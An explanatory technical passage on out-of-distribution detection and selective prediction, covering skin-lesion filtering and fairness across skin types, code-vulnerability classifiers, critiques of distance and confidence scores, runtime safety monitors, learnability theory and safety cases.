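Schreyer's dissertation also tests SAGE on a natural shift. The training data were 9,013 images from HAM10000, a collection of skin lesions photographed in Australia and Austria through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. The new images came from Argentina (HIBA), Brazil (UFES) and the United States (DDI), and many were smartphone photographs. SAGE used a ResNet50 encoder with 32 dimensions. The predictor, a separate network also trained on HAM10000, classified lesions as malignant or benign.

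The main test set had 500 images from each of the four collections, with three benign lesions for every malignant one. Filtering at a threshold of 0.2 raised the predictor's AUC from 0.82 to 0.95. The AUC is the chance that the predictor gives a random malignant lesion a higher malignancy score than a random benign one. On the HAM10000 training images, the AUC rose from 0.96 to 0.98.

The filter kept 436 of the 500 HAM10000 test images (87.2%) but only 42 of the 500 DDI images (8.4%). It rejected most of the images from the other collections, so HAM10000's share rose from a quarter of the test set to more than a third of the images that remained. This is the mixture effect again, since the predictor had been trained on HAM10000. Some of the HAM10000 test images may even have been in the predictor's training set, because Schreyer split the collection for SAGE after the predictor had been trained.

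The mixture of collections doesn't fully explain the improvement. Filtering also improved the AUC separately for smartphone images, for dermatoscope images and for every group of skin types. HAM10000 has no skin-type labels, so its growing share can't account for the improvement within the skin-type groups. The filter may still have helped by removing unfamiliar diagnoses. About 45% of DDI's lesions have diagnoses that HAM10000 lacks, and across the new collections such lesions averaged a score of 0.12, compared with 0.22 for lesions with familiar diagnoses.

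To find out what lowered the scores, Schreyer labelled 12 visible features in the 4,527 new images. Images with a ruler scored 51.4% lower than the baseline, and those with a camera flash scored 10.7% lower. Dense hair lowered the average score by 63.2%, or by 94.7% when the background was also something other than skin. These findings are useful because a clinic can remove the ruler and retake the photograph.

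The results for unfamiliar cancers are more worrying. HAM10000 contains melanoma and basal cell carcinoma but not squamous cell carcinoma, cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, Kaposi sarcoma or metastatic carcinoma. At a threshold of 0.2, accuracy among lesions that passed the filter rose by 19.6% for the two familiar cancers but fell by 3.6% for the four unfamiliar ones. Every lesion in this comparison is malignant, so accuracy is the share of cancers that the predictor detects.

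Schreyer also reports that, with a threshold of 0.151, the filter rejected an average of 88% of the unfamiliar cancers that the predictor had missed. This prevents many false reassurances if someone examines the rejected images. But the figure doesn't show that the filter detects the predictor's errors. A filter that rejected 88% of all unfamiliar cancers, whether or not the predictor had missed them, would also reject about 88% of the missed ones, and the predictor's accuracy on the remaining unfamiliar cancers wouldn't change.

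### Who loses service

Filtering by SAGE score can reject images of dark skin more often than images of light skin. Dermatologists often describe skin by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. Among lesions with familiar diagnoses, the middle half of SAGE scores ran from 0.07 to 0.26 for types I and II, and from 0.03 to 0.14 for types V and VI. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore pass more than a quarter of these images for types I and II, but less than a quarter for types V and VI. A ruler in the image lowered the average score by 38.9% on the lightest skin and by 75.0% on the darkest, possibly because a bright ruler contrasts more with dark skin.

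Schreyer found that the differences between skin types mostly disappeared after removing images with rulers, flash, dense hair, visible background or low contrast between lesion and skin. Comparing the lightest and darkest groups then gave a p-value of 0.06. This is weak evidence that the groups are equal, since a test on a small group can miss a real difference. The cleaning also removed 44% of the images, and a filter in a clinic has to process the photographs it receives.

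Average coverage can hide such differences. If coverage is 40% for 900 patients and 10% for another 100, overall coverage is 37%, close to the first group's. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that refusing uncertain predictions generally raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gaps between groups. Refusal worked better for models that were equally accurate across groups before any filtering. The paper leaves the fairness of unequal coverage to future work.

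*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) describes a way to set the refusal rate for each group. A looser threshold for dark skin would give those patients more predictions, but the added predictions would be on images less like the training data, so more of them might be wrong. The better remedy is to collect more training images of dark skin. According to Schreyer, only 0.28% of the training cases for DermAssist, a Google Health tool, came from patients with the darkest skin type.

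The harm done by a refusal depends on what happens next. If a dermatologist sees every refused patient the same week, those patients may receive better care than the rest. If people use the tool because they have no dermatologist nearby, a refusal may leave them without any assessment.

### One model's distances and another model's errors

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, October 2026) describes a filter that, like SAGE, measures distance in one model and uses it to judge another. Its models are trained to decide whether a piece of C or C++ code contains a security flaw. The data consist of 8,065 pairs, each containing a flawed function and its repaired version, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The OOD test code came from new patterns of repair, software projects withheld from training,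 and flaws disclosed in 2024.

The distances came from CodeBERT, a small language model for code. The best version used whitened embeddings from its third layer and the cosine distance to the single nearest training function. It separated familiar from OOD code with an average AUROC of 0.739, compared with an average of 0.613 across all the layers and settings tested with whitening. The best version was chosen by its results on these same OOD groups, so 0.739 is probably a little optimistic.

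They then sorted the test functions by distance and divided them into ten equal groups. The accuracy of a fine-tuned CodeBERT fell from 83.4% in the nearest group to 47.9% in the farthest. Yet the AUROC for ranking its individual errors by distance was only 0.593. The two results are compatible because the accuracy comparison covers only the extreme groups and leaves out the many functions in between.

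On the risk-coverage curve, keeping only the nearest 30% of functions raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.6%. Accuracy was 53.4% on the farthest 40%, which implies about 62% on the remaining 30%.

| Functions answered | Accuracy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 30% | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| Nearest 60% | about 67% | about 33% |
| All | 61.4% | 38.6% |

Refusing 70% of the code thus removes only about a quarter of the risk.

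CodeBERT's distance only weakly predicted the errors of the other model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which is more than 50 times larger. It ranked them with an AUROC of 0.556, although Qwen's accuracy fell from 68.0% on the nearest code to 53.9% on the farthest. Qwen's average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%. Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that distance provides information that confidence doesn't, but a stable average doesn't establish this, because confidence could still rank the individual errors within each group better than distance does. CodeBERT computes a distance in under 5 milliseconds, so a system can screen code before running the large model.

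Accuracy depended on the kind of shift as much as on its size. Code from 2024 lay farthest from the training data, with an average distance of 0.705, and the fine-tuned CodeBERT classified 57.4% of it correctly. Code from unfamiliar projects was closer, at about 0.65, but the model classified only 51.7% of it correctly. A filter based on distance would tend to reject the 2024 code first, although the model did worse on code from unfamiliar projects.

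This is probably because the model's errors depend on which training examples the new code resembles. The model wrongly flagged 50.7% of repaired functions from unfamiliar projects, which lay closer, on average, to the centre of the flawed training functions than to the centre of the repaired ones. Across all repaired functions, the false-alarm rate rose from 9.4% among the 10% least similar to flawed code to 58.8% among the 10% most similar. An ordinary kNN distance misses this difference because it ignores the neighbours' labels.

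Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest planning for each kind of shift separately. A team that checks unfamiliar projects needs reviewers to handle false alarms. With newer code, missed flaws are the greater concern. The model labelled 45.5% of the flawed functions safe, and reviewers who look only at its warnings would never see those functions.

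## What a good score does not guarantee

A prediction can be unreliable even when the input gets a good OOD score. The input may still differ from the training data in a way that matters, and the model can also be wrong about inputs that do resemble it.

Nearest-neighbour distance between embeddings can miss an unfamiliar input if the encoder discards the features that make it different. Some of the crystal networks in *MOOD* had discarded the differences between familiar and unfamiliar crystals, so no distance between their embeddings could detect those differences. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a related failure in a network that helps aircraft to land. A camera image can look valid and produce a confident output even though the internal features that normally support that output are missing. The paper proposes checking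 for those features directly and discarding the prediction if they are absent.

The correct label can also change while the inputs stay the same, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift. Suppose a hospital lowers its threshold for calling a lung nodule suspicious from 8 mm to 6 mm. If 15% of nodules measure between 6 and 8 mm, a model that was 95% accurate on nodules of every size drops to about 82%. An OOD score depends only on the input, the training data and the trained networks, so the scans get the same scores as before, and the AUROC for telling new scans from old ones is exactly 0.5.

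Models also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. Guérin and colleagues tested a ResNet34 that misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images it had trained on, even though each of those 127 is at distance zero from a stored embedding. A low average error on familiar inputs can also hide a high error on one group. In Schreyer's skin-lesion test, filtering slightly lowered the detection rate for types of cancer absent from the training data.

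Finally, an attacker can build an input to score well. Guérin and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as deliberate changes, too small for a person to notice, that make a network fail with high confidence. Blur and noise aren't aimed at the detector, but an attacker who knows the score can look for changes that keep it in the ordinary range. An autoencoder can perfectly copy points far from its training data, which suggests that such inputs can exist. The conformal guarantee doesn't help, since it covers only inputs exchangeable with the held-out ones.

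A bad score doesn't guarantee a wrong prediction either. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10's test images, the ResNet34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one. They also question whether such images are OOD, citing earlier work showing that even ordinary test images almost never lie between training images in pixel space, so a network almost always has to extrapolate.

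### What distance and uncertainty measure

Li and colleagues object more generally that embedding distance, confidence and entropy don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Embedding distance measures whether the network's features for the input are unusual, while confidence and entropy measure how clearly one of the known labels fits. They argue that small changes to the scores can't fix this, because a classifier has no reason to learn features beyond those that separate its own classes.

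In one simple example, a ResNet18 learned to classify CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. The OOD inputs were dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the embeddings of dogs lay almost entirely among those of cats. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

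To measure the problem on ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from labelled embeddings of both ImageNet and OOD images. No real detector has this information, yet the oracle still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a dataset whose classes don't overlap with ImageNet's 1,000. The gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 is better read as an estimate of how much information the features lack than as an irreducible error for every feature-based method, which is what Li and colleagues call it, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a distance detects.

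Even when the features contain the information, irrelevant dimensions may obscure it when a distance is computed. Li and colleagues applied PCA to the familiar and OOD embeddings together and kept the number of directions that worked best for the Mahalanobis distance, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. This isn't possible for a real detector because choosing the directions requires the OOD data. The choice also didn't transfer to other OOD datasets. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and iNaturalist's photographs of species.

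A network can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network tends to be unsure which label to give them. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the familiar inputs, confidence separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about striped textures, which have no correct ImageNet label, as about ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, an average of 66.5% of OOD images passed a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images.

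They report similar results for BART, a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, about 95% of the sentence pairs passed the threshold. (For a second dataset, QNLI, the paper's text gives at least 92%, but its table gives 83% to 88%.) SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so BART may classify many of the SNLI pairs correctly, in which case accepting them does no harm.

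### Remedies that don't remove the gap

One response is to combine signals, as SAGE does. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis distance to a normalised softmax confidence. The sum helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Neither score can separate inputs that have the same embedding. SAGE's reconstruction error is a partial exception, but Li and colleagues didn't test a combination that included reconstruction error.

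They also reject disagreement between models as a principled solution. They trained a network's Bayesian last layer on increasing numbers of images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more images, the range of plausible weights narrowed and OOD detection worsened, approaching that of a single network. They argue that disagreement can't measure whether an input is OOD, because it would disappear with unlimited data even though OOD inputs would still exist. This argument applies best to models that enough data would determine completely. In the earlier two-weight example, where every training input has $x_2 = 0$, more data of the same kind never determine $w_2$, so the disagreement persists.

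Training on OOD examples helps with some shifts but can do harm on others. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about a chosen set of OOD images, improved detection on most datasets of new classes but lowered accuracy on images with covariate shift by more than 10%. Presumably, a network trained to be uncertain about unusual images is also less able to classify familiar objects in altered images, such as a blurred photo of a cat.

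Another method adds a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

Larger encoders reduce the problem slowly. The largest that Li and colleagues tested was ViT-G/14, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, and the oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Practical detectors did worse than the oracle. With softmax confidence, 56% of ImageNet-OOD images passed the usual threshold for ViT-G/14, compared with 77% for a ResNet50.

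The objection to the kNN distance also applies to a model that estimates the training distribution $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ directly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is OOD also depends on $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, and the training data contain no information about that. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the true familiar density ranks them by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking them by $x$ itself gives 0.921. A model can produce the second ranking only if its mean is far below zero, in which case it describes the familiar data very poorly.

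A user who doesn't know which way inputs will shift still has good reason to rank by the true density rather than by $x$. If the OOD inputs in the example had a mean of −2 instead, ranking by $x$ would give an AUROC of 0.079, while ranking by the density would give 0.855, as before.

Density also depends on how finely a model describes its inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and the breeds within each species are too, every dog breed makes up 0.05% of the data and every cat breed 5%. A model that learns these frequencies rates a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, although both are familiar. A coarser model that ignores breeds is more useful for detecting other animals.

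### Judging a score by the errors it catches

Even if most of this is true, the scores can help a user who only wants to avoid wrong predictions. Li and colleagues show that a score doesn't reliably indicate where an input came from. A score can still rank inputs by their risk of error, as confidence did in Gogulapati's test.

Judging a score by whether it predicts errors also changes whether some of Li and colleagues' examples count as failures. Low confidence about a photograph of several objects is a mistake if the aim is to detect OOD images, but it is reasonable if the aim is to avoid errors, since the network may well choose an object other than the labelled one. The dog example is a failure under either standard, because a network that knows only aeroplanes, cats and trucks is wrong about every dog.

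Guérin and colleagues judge safety monitors by how well they catch a model's errors. To test how much even a perfect OOD detector would achieve, they used the known origin of each image to reject every OOD input and accept every familiar one. They tested two networks on each of 27 pairs of familiar and OOD datasets, which covered new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks.

With new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in at least half of the cases, because the errors it missed were on familiar images. All of its rejections were justified, since no prediction for a new class can be right. With covariate shifts and adversarial attacks, it missed more errors and rejected many correct predictions.

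The table shows how this happens when images are brightened. It applies the accuracies that Guérin and colleagues report to an equal mix of original and brightened images, with a hypothetical detector that rejects all the brightened images and none of the originals.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Share of all errors caught | Share of rejections that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
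| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

Even at the highest brightness, a perfect OOD detector misses 9% of the errors, and more than a third of its rejections are unnecessary.

Which detector looks best also depends on whether the test measures OOD detection or how many of the network's errors are caught. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, including softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which rejects an input if its features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of the network's errors, but this advantage didn't show in the OOD detection results. For detectors that need a threshold, they used the known answers to choose the best threshold, so a deployed system would probably do worse.

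They conclude that the misclassified training images shouldn't count as examples of safe inputs if the aim is to catch errors. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of its rejections that were errors. It is also easy to leave such images out of the reference set for a kNN distance, as CANARY already does.

Later work has adopted the error standard but kept OOD detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests three monitors, each with a different job, on a network that locates runways in simulated landing images. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits the system was designed for. The second compares four image properties, including brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third examines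 the network's internal features. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The first two columns of figures are shares of all images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

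Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, and the paper stresses how well they complement one another. But if the system had rejected images at random, about 20% of the rejections would have been errors. The first two monitors did little better than that, and only the internal features were much use for picking out errors.

The paper also tested the image-property monitor on corrupted images and reports strong safety gains. With the mildest Gaussian noise, for example, the monitor caught every error, but it did so by rejecting 99.8% of the images, and the network was right on 68% of them. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the images but on only 31% of those that the monitor rejected, so random rejection would have done better. The paper argues that a high rejection rate is acceptable when such corruptions are rare. That may be true for a system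 with a human pilot ready to take over, but these results mean that the monitor detects corruption rather than error.

Applying the error standard requires correct labels. A developer can label a test set, but the inputs that matter most are those no one has labelled or foreseen.

### What theory allows

No algorithm can learn to detect every kind of OOD input from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues prove this within a standard framework of learning theory in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's error rate converges to the best possible rate as the training set grows, for every pair of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration.

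Overlap between the two distributions is the first obstacle. Let $\alpha$ be the share of inputs that are OOD. For a detector $h$, let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the share of familiar inputs that it rejects and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Leaving aside the choice between known classes, its overall error is

$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

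Fang and colleagues show that detection can be learnable only if the best achievable errors satisfy

$$\min_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\min_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \min_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

for every $\alpha$. (They use the infimum, which covers cases where no detector attains the minimum.) Suppose the two distributions are identical. Accepting everything makes $R_{\text{in}}$ zero and rejecting everything makes $R_{\text{out}}$ zero, so the right side is always zero. The left side is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. The best detector accepts everything when OOD inputs are rare and rejects everything when they are common, but the training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which to do.

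Even when the training and OOD distributions don't overlap, detection may not be learnable. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the training set contains 1,000 values between 0 and 1. A new value between two of them might come from an unsampled part of the training distribution, or from an OOD distribution that occupies the gaps. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{784}$ possible 28 × 28 images with 256 shades of grey, so finiteness is little help in practice.

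Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable under the stronger assumption that OOD images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar limits for the AUROC. In both versions, Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

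Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that a gap between the distributions makes a large difference. Their method accepts an input only if no OOD distribution consistent with the training data could have produced it. If every OOD input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible familiar input, the method accepts exactly the inputs within $\tau$ of a training point, which is the same as thresholding the kNN distance at $\tau$ with $k=1$. This detector never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

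However, the number of training inputs it needs has no general limit unless the familiar inputs lie within a bounded region. Even then, the number can be enormous. A cube with sides of $10\tau$ contains 100 cells of side $\tau$ in two dimensions but $10^{16}$ in the 16 dimensions of SAGE's CIFAR-10 space, though real embeddings may occupy only a small part of that cube. More fundamentally, $\tau$ is unknown, and images that look different can still have overlapping embeddings, as dogs and cats did in Li and colleagues' network.

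### The same images, two accuracies

Estimating a model's accuracy on a new dataset without labels also requires assumptions about the shift. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that even someone who knows the full training distribution $P(x, y)$ and the new distribution of inputs can identify the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if those assumptions completely determine the new rule $P(y \mid x)$.

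Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever a chest scan shows a shadow. In the training data, half of the patients are sick, and a shadow appears in 90% of sick patients and 40% of healthy ones. The model's accuracy is therefore 75%. At a new hospital, 85% of scans show a shadow, which could have happened in two ways:

- The hospital treats more sick patients, but shadows are as common as before among the sick and among the healthy. In that case 90% of the patients are sick, and the model's accuracy is 87%.
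- The hospital mostly receives patients whose earlier scans showed a shadow, but a shadow means the same as before. About 69% of patients with a shadow are sick, as in the training data, and the accuracy is 72%.

The new scans are the same in both cases, so all their distances, reconstruction errors and confidence scores are too. But accuracy has risen in the first case and fallen in the second, and no calculation on the unlabelled scans can show which case is real.

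Estimates can still be useful. The confidence-threshold method from the first section, which comes from the same paper, predicted accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods on a range of shifts, though Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail on others. Measuring accuracy directly on 100 labelled scans from the new hospital would generally be enough to tell the two cases apart, because the result would usually be within about 7 points of the true accuracy if that is 87%, or 9 points if it is 72%.

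Researchers have also looked for warning signs in the training data. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry* reports that conventional measures of a network didn't reliably predict how well it generalised to new classes. Networks that compressed the embeddings of each familiar object into fewer dimensions tended to generalise worse. This is another reason for caution about centre loss, which pulls each class towards a single point. The finding comes from comparing networks, so it can help a developer choose between them but can't show whether an individual prediction is reliable.

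### What safety assurance requires beyond a score

Engineers who have to justify a system's safety treat an OOD detector as one piece of evidence among many. They usually present this evidence in a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Someone has to approve the safety case before deployment, and the operators have to maintain it for as long as the system runs.

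A safety case begins with the operational design domain, the conditions the system is meant to work in, such as the heaviest rain or the range of lighting. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three reasons an input may be a problem. It may lie outside this domain, as a Chinese traffic sign does for a car built for Europe, it may be inside the domain but rare in the training data, or the model may have failed to learn it despite sufficient data. Distance to the training data is better suited to detecting the first two problems than the third, because an input the model failed to learn may still resemble many training examples.

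The requirements for the detector should be measurable. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, rather than asking for "a robust OOD detector". People independent of the developers should then test the model before deployment. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and similar approximations to Bayesian uncertainty suitable for testing and for less critical uses, but insufficient for most safety-critical systems in operation.

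Monitoring a running system has to cover both sudden and slow changes. A lighting failure in a warehouse changes a robot's images at once, while growing plants change an agricultural robot's surroundings over weeks. A threshold on single inputs can miss the slow change, because each image may look normal. Suppose a filter normally flags 5% of inputs, or 50 in 1,000, and one week it flags 80 in 1,000. If the usual rate is well established and the inputs are independent, this is more than four standard deviations above the expected number, so something has probably changed.

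Such monitoring can't detect a concept shift, because the scores don't change. Detecting one requires labels from the place where the system operates. Garg and colleagues describe collecting these labels as the straightforward way to assess a model under shift, but warn that it can be too expensive and slow, especially if conditions continue to change. Labelling a small random sample regularly is a compromise. If the true accuracy is 90%, a sample of 100 measures it to within about 6 percentage points and a sample of 400 to within about 3, at 95% confidence. The sample should include inputs that the filter accepted, because reviewing only the rejected ones misses the errors that got through.

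Each alarm also needs a planned response. Besides human review and a safe fallback, Hodge and colleagues mention retraining the model. They point out that a blurred road sign and an entirely new one may need different responses, which is another reason to store the individual signals. Retraining can also require updating the detector and the safety case. If the encoder changes, the old embeddings no longer match the new ones, so developers have to rebuild the reference set, choose a new threshold and repeat the tests.
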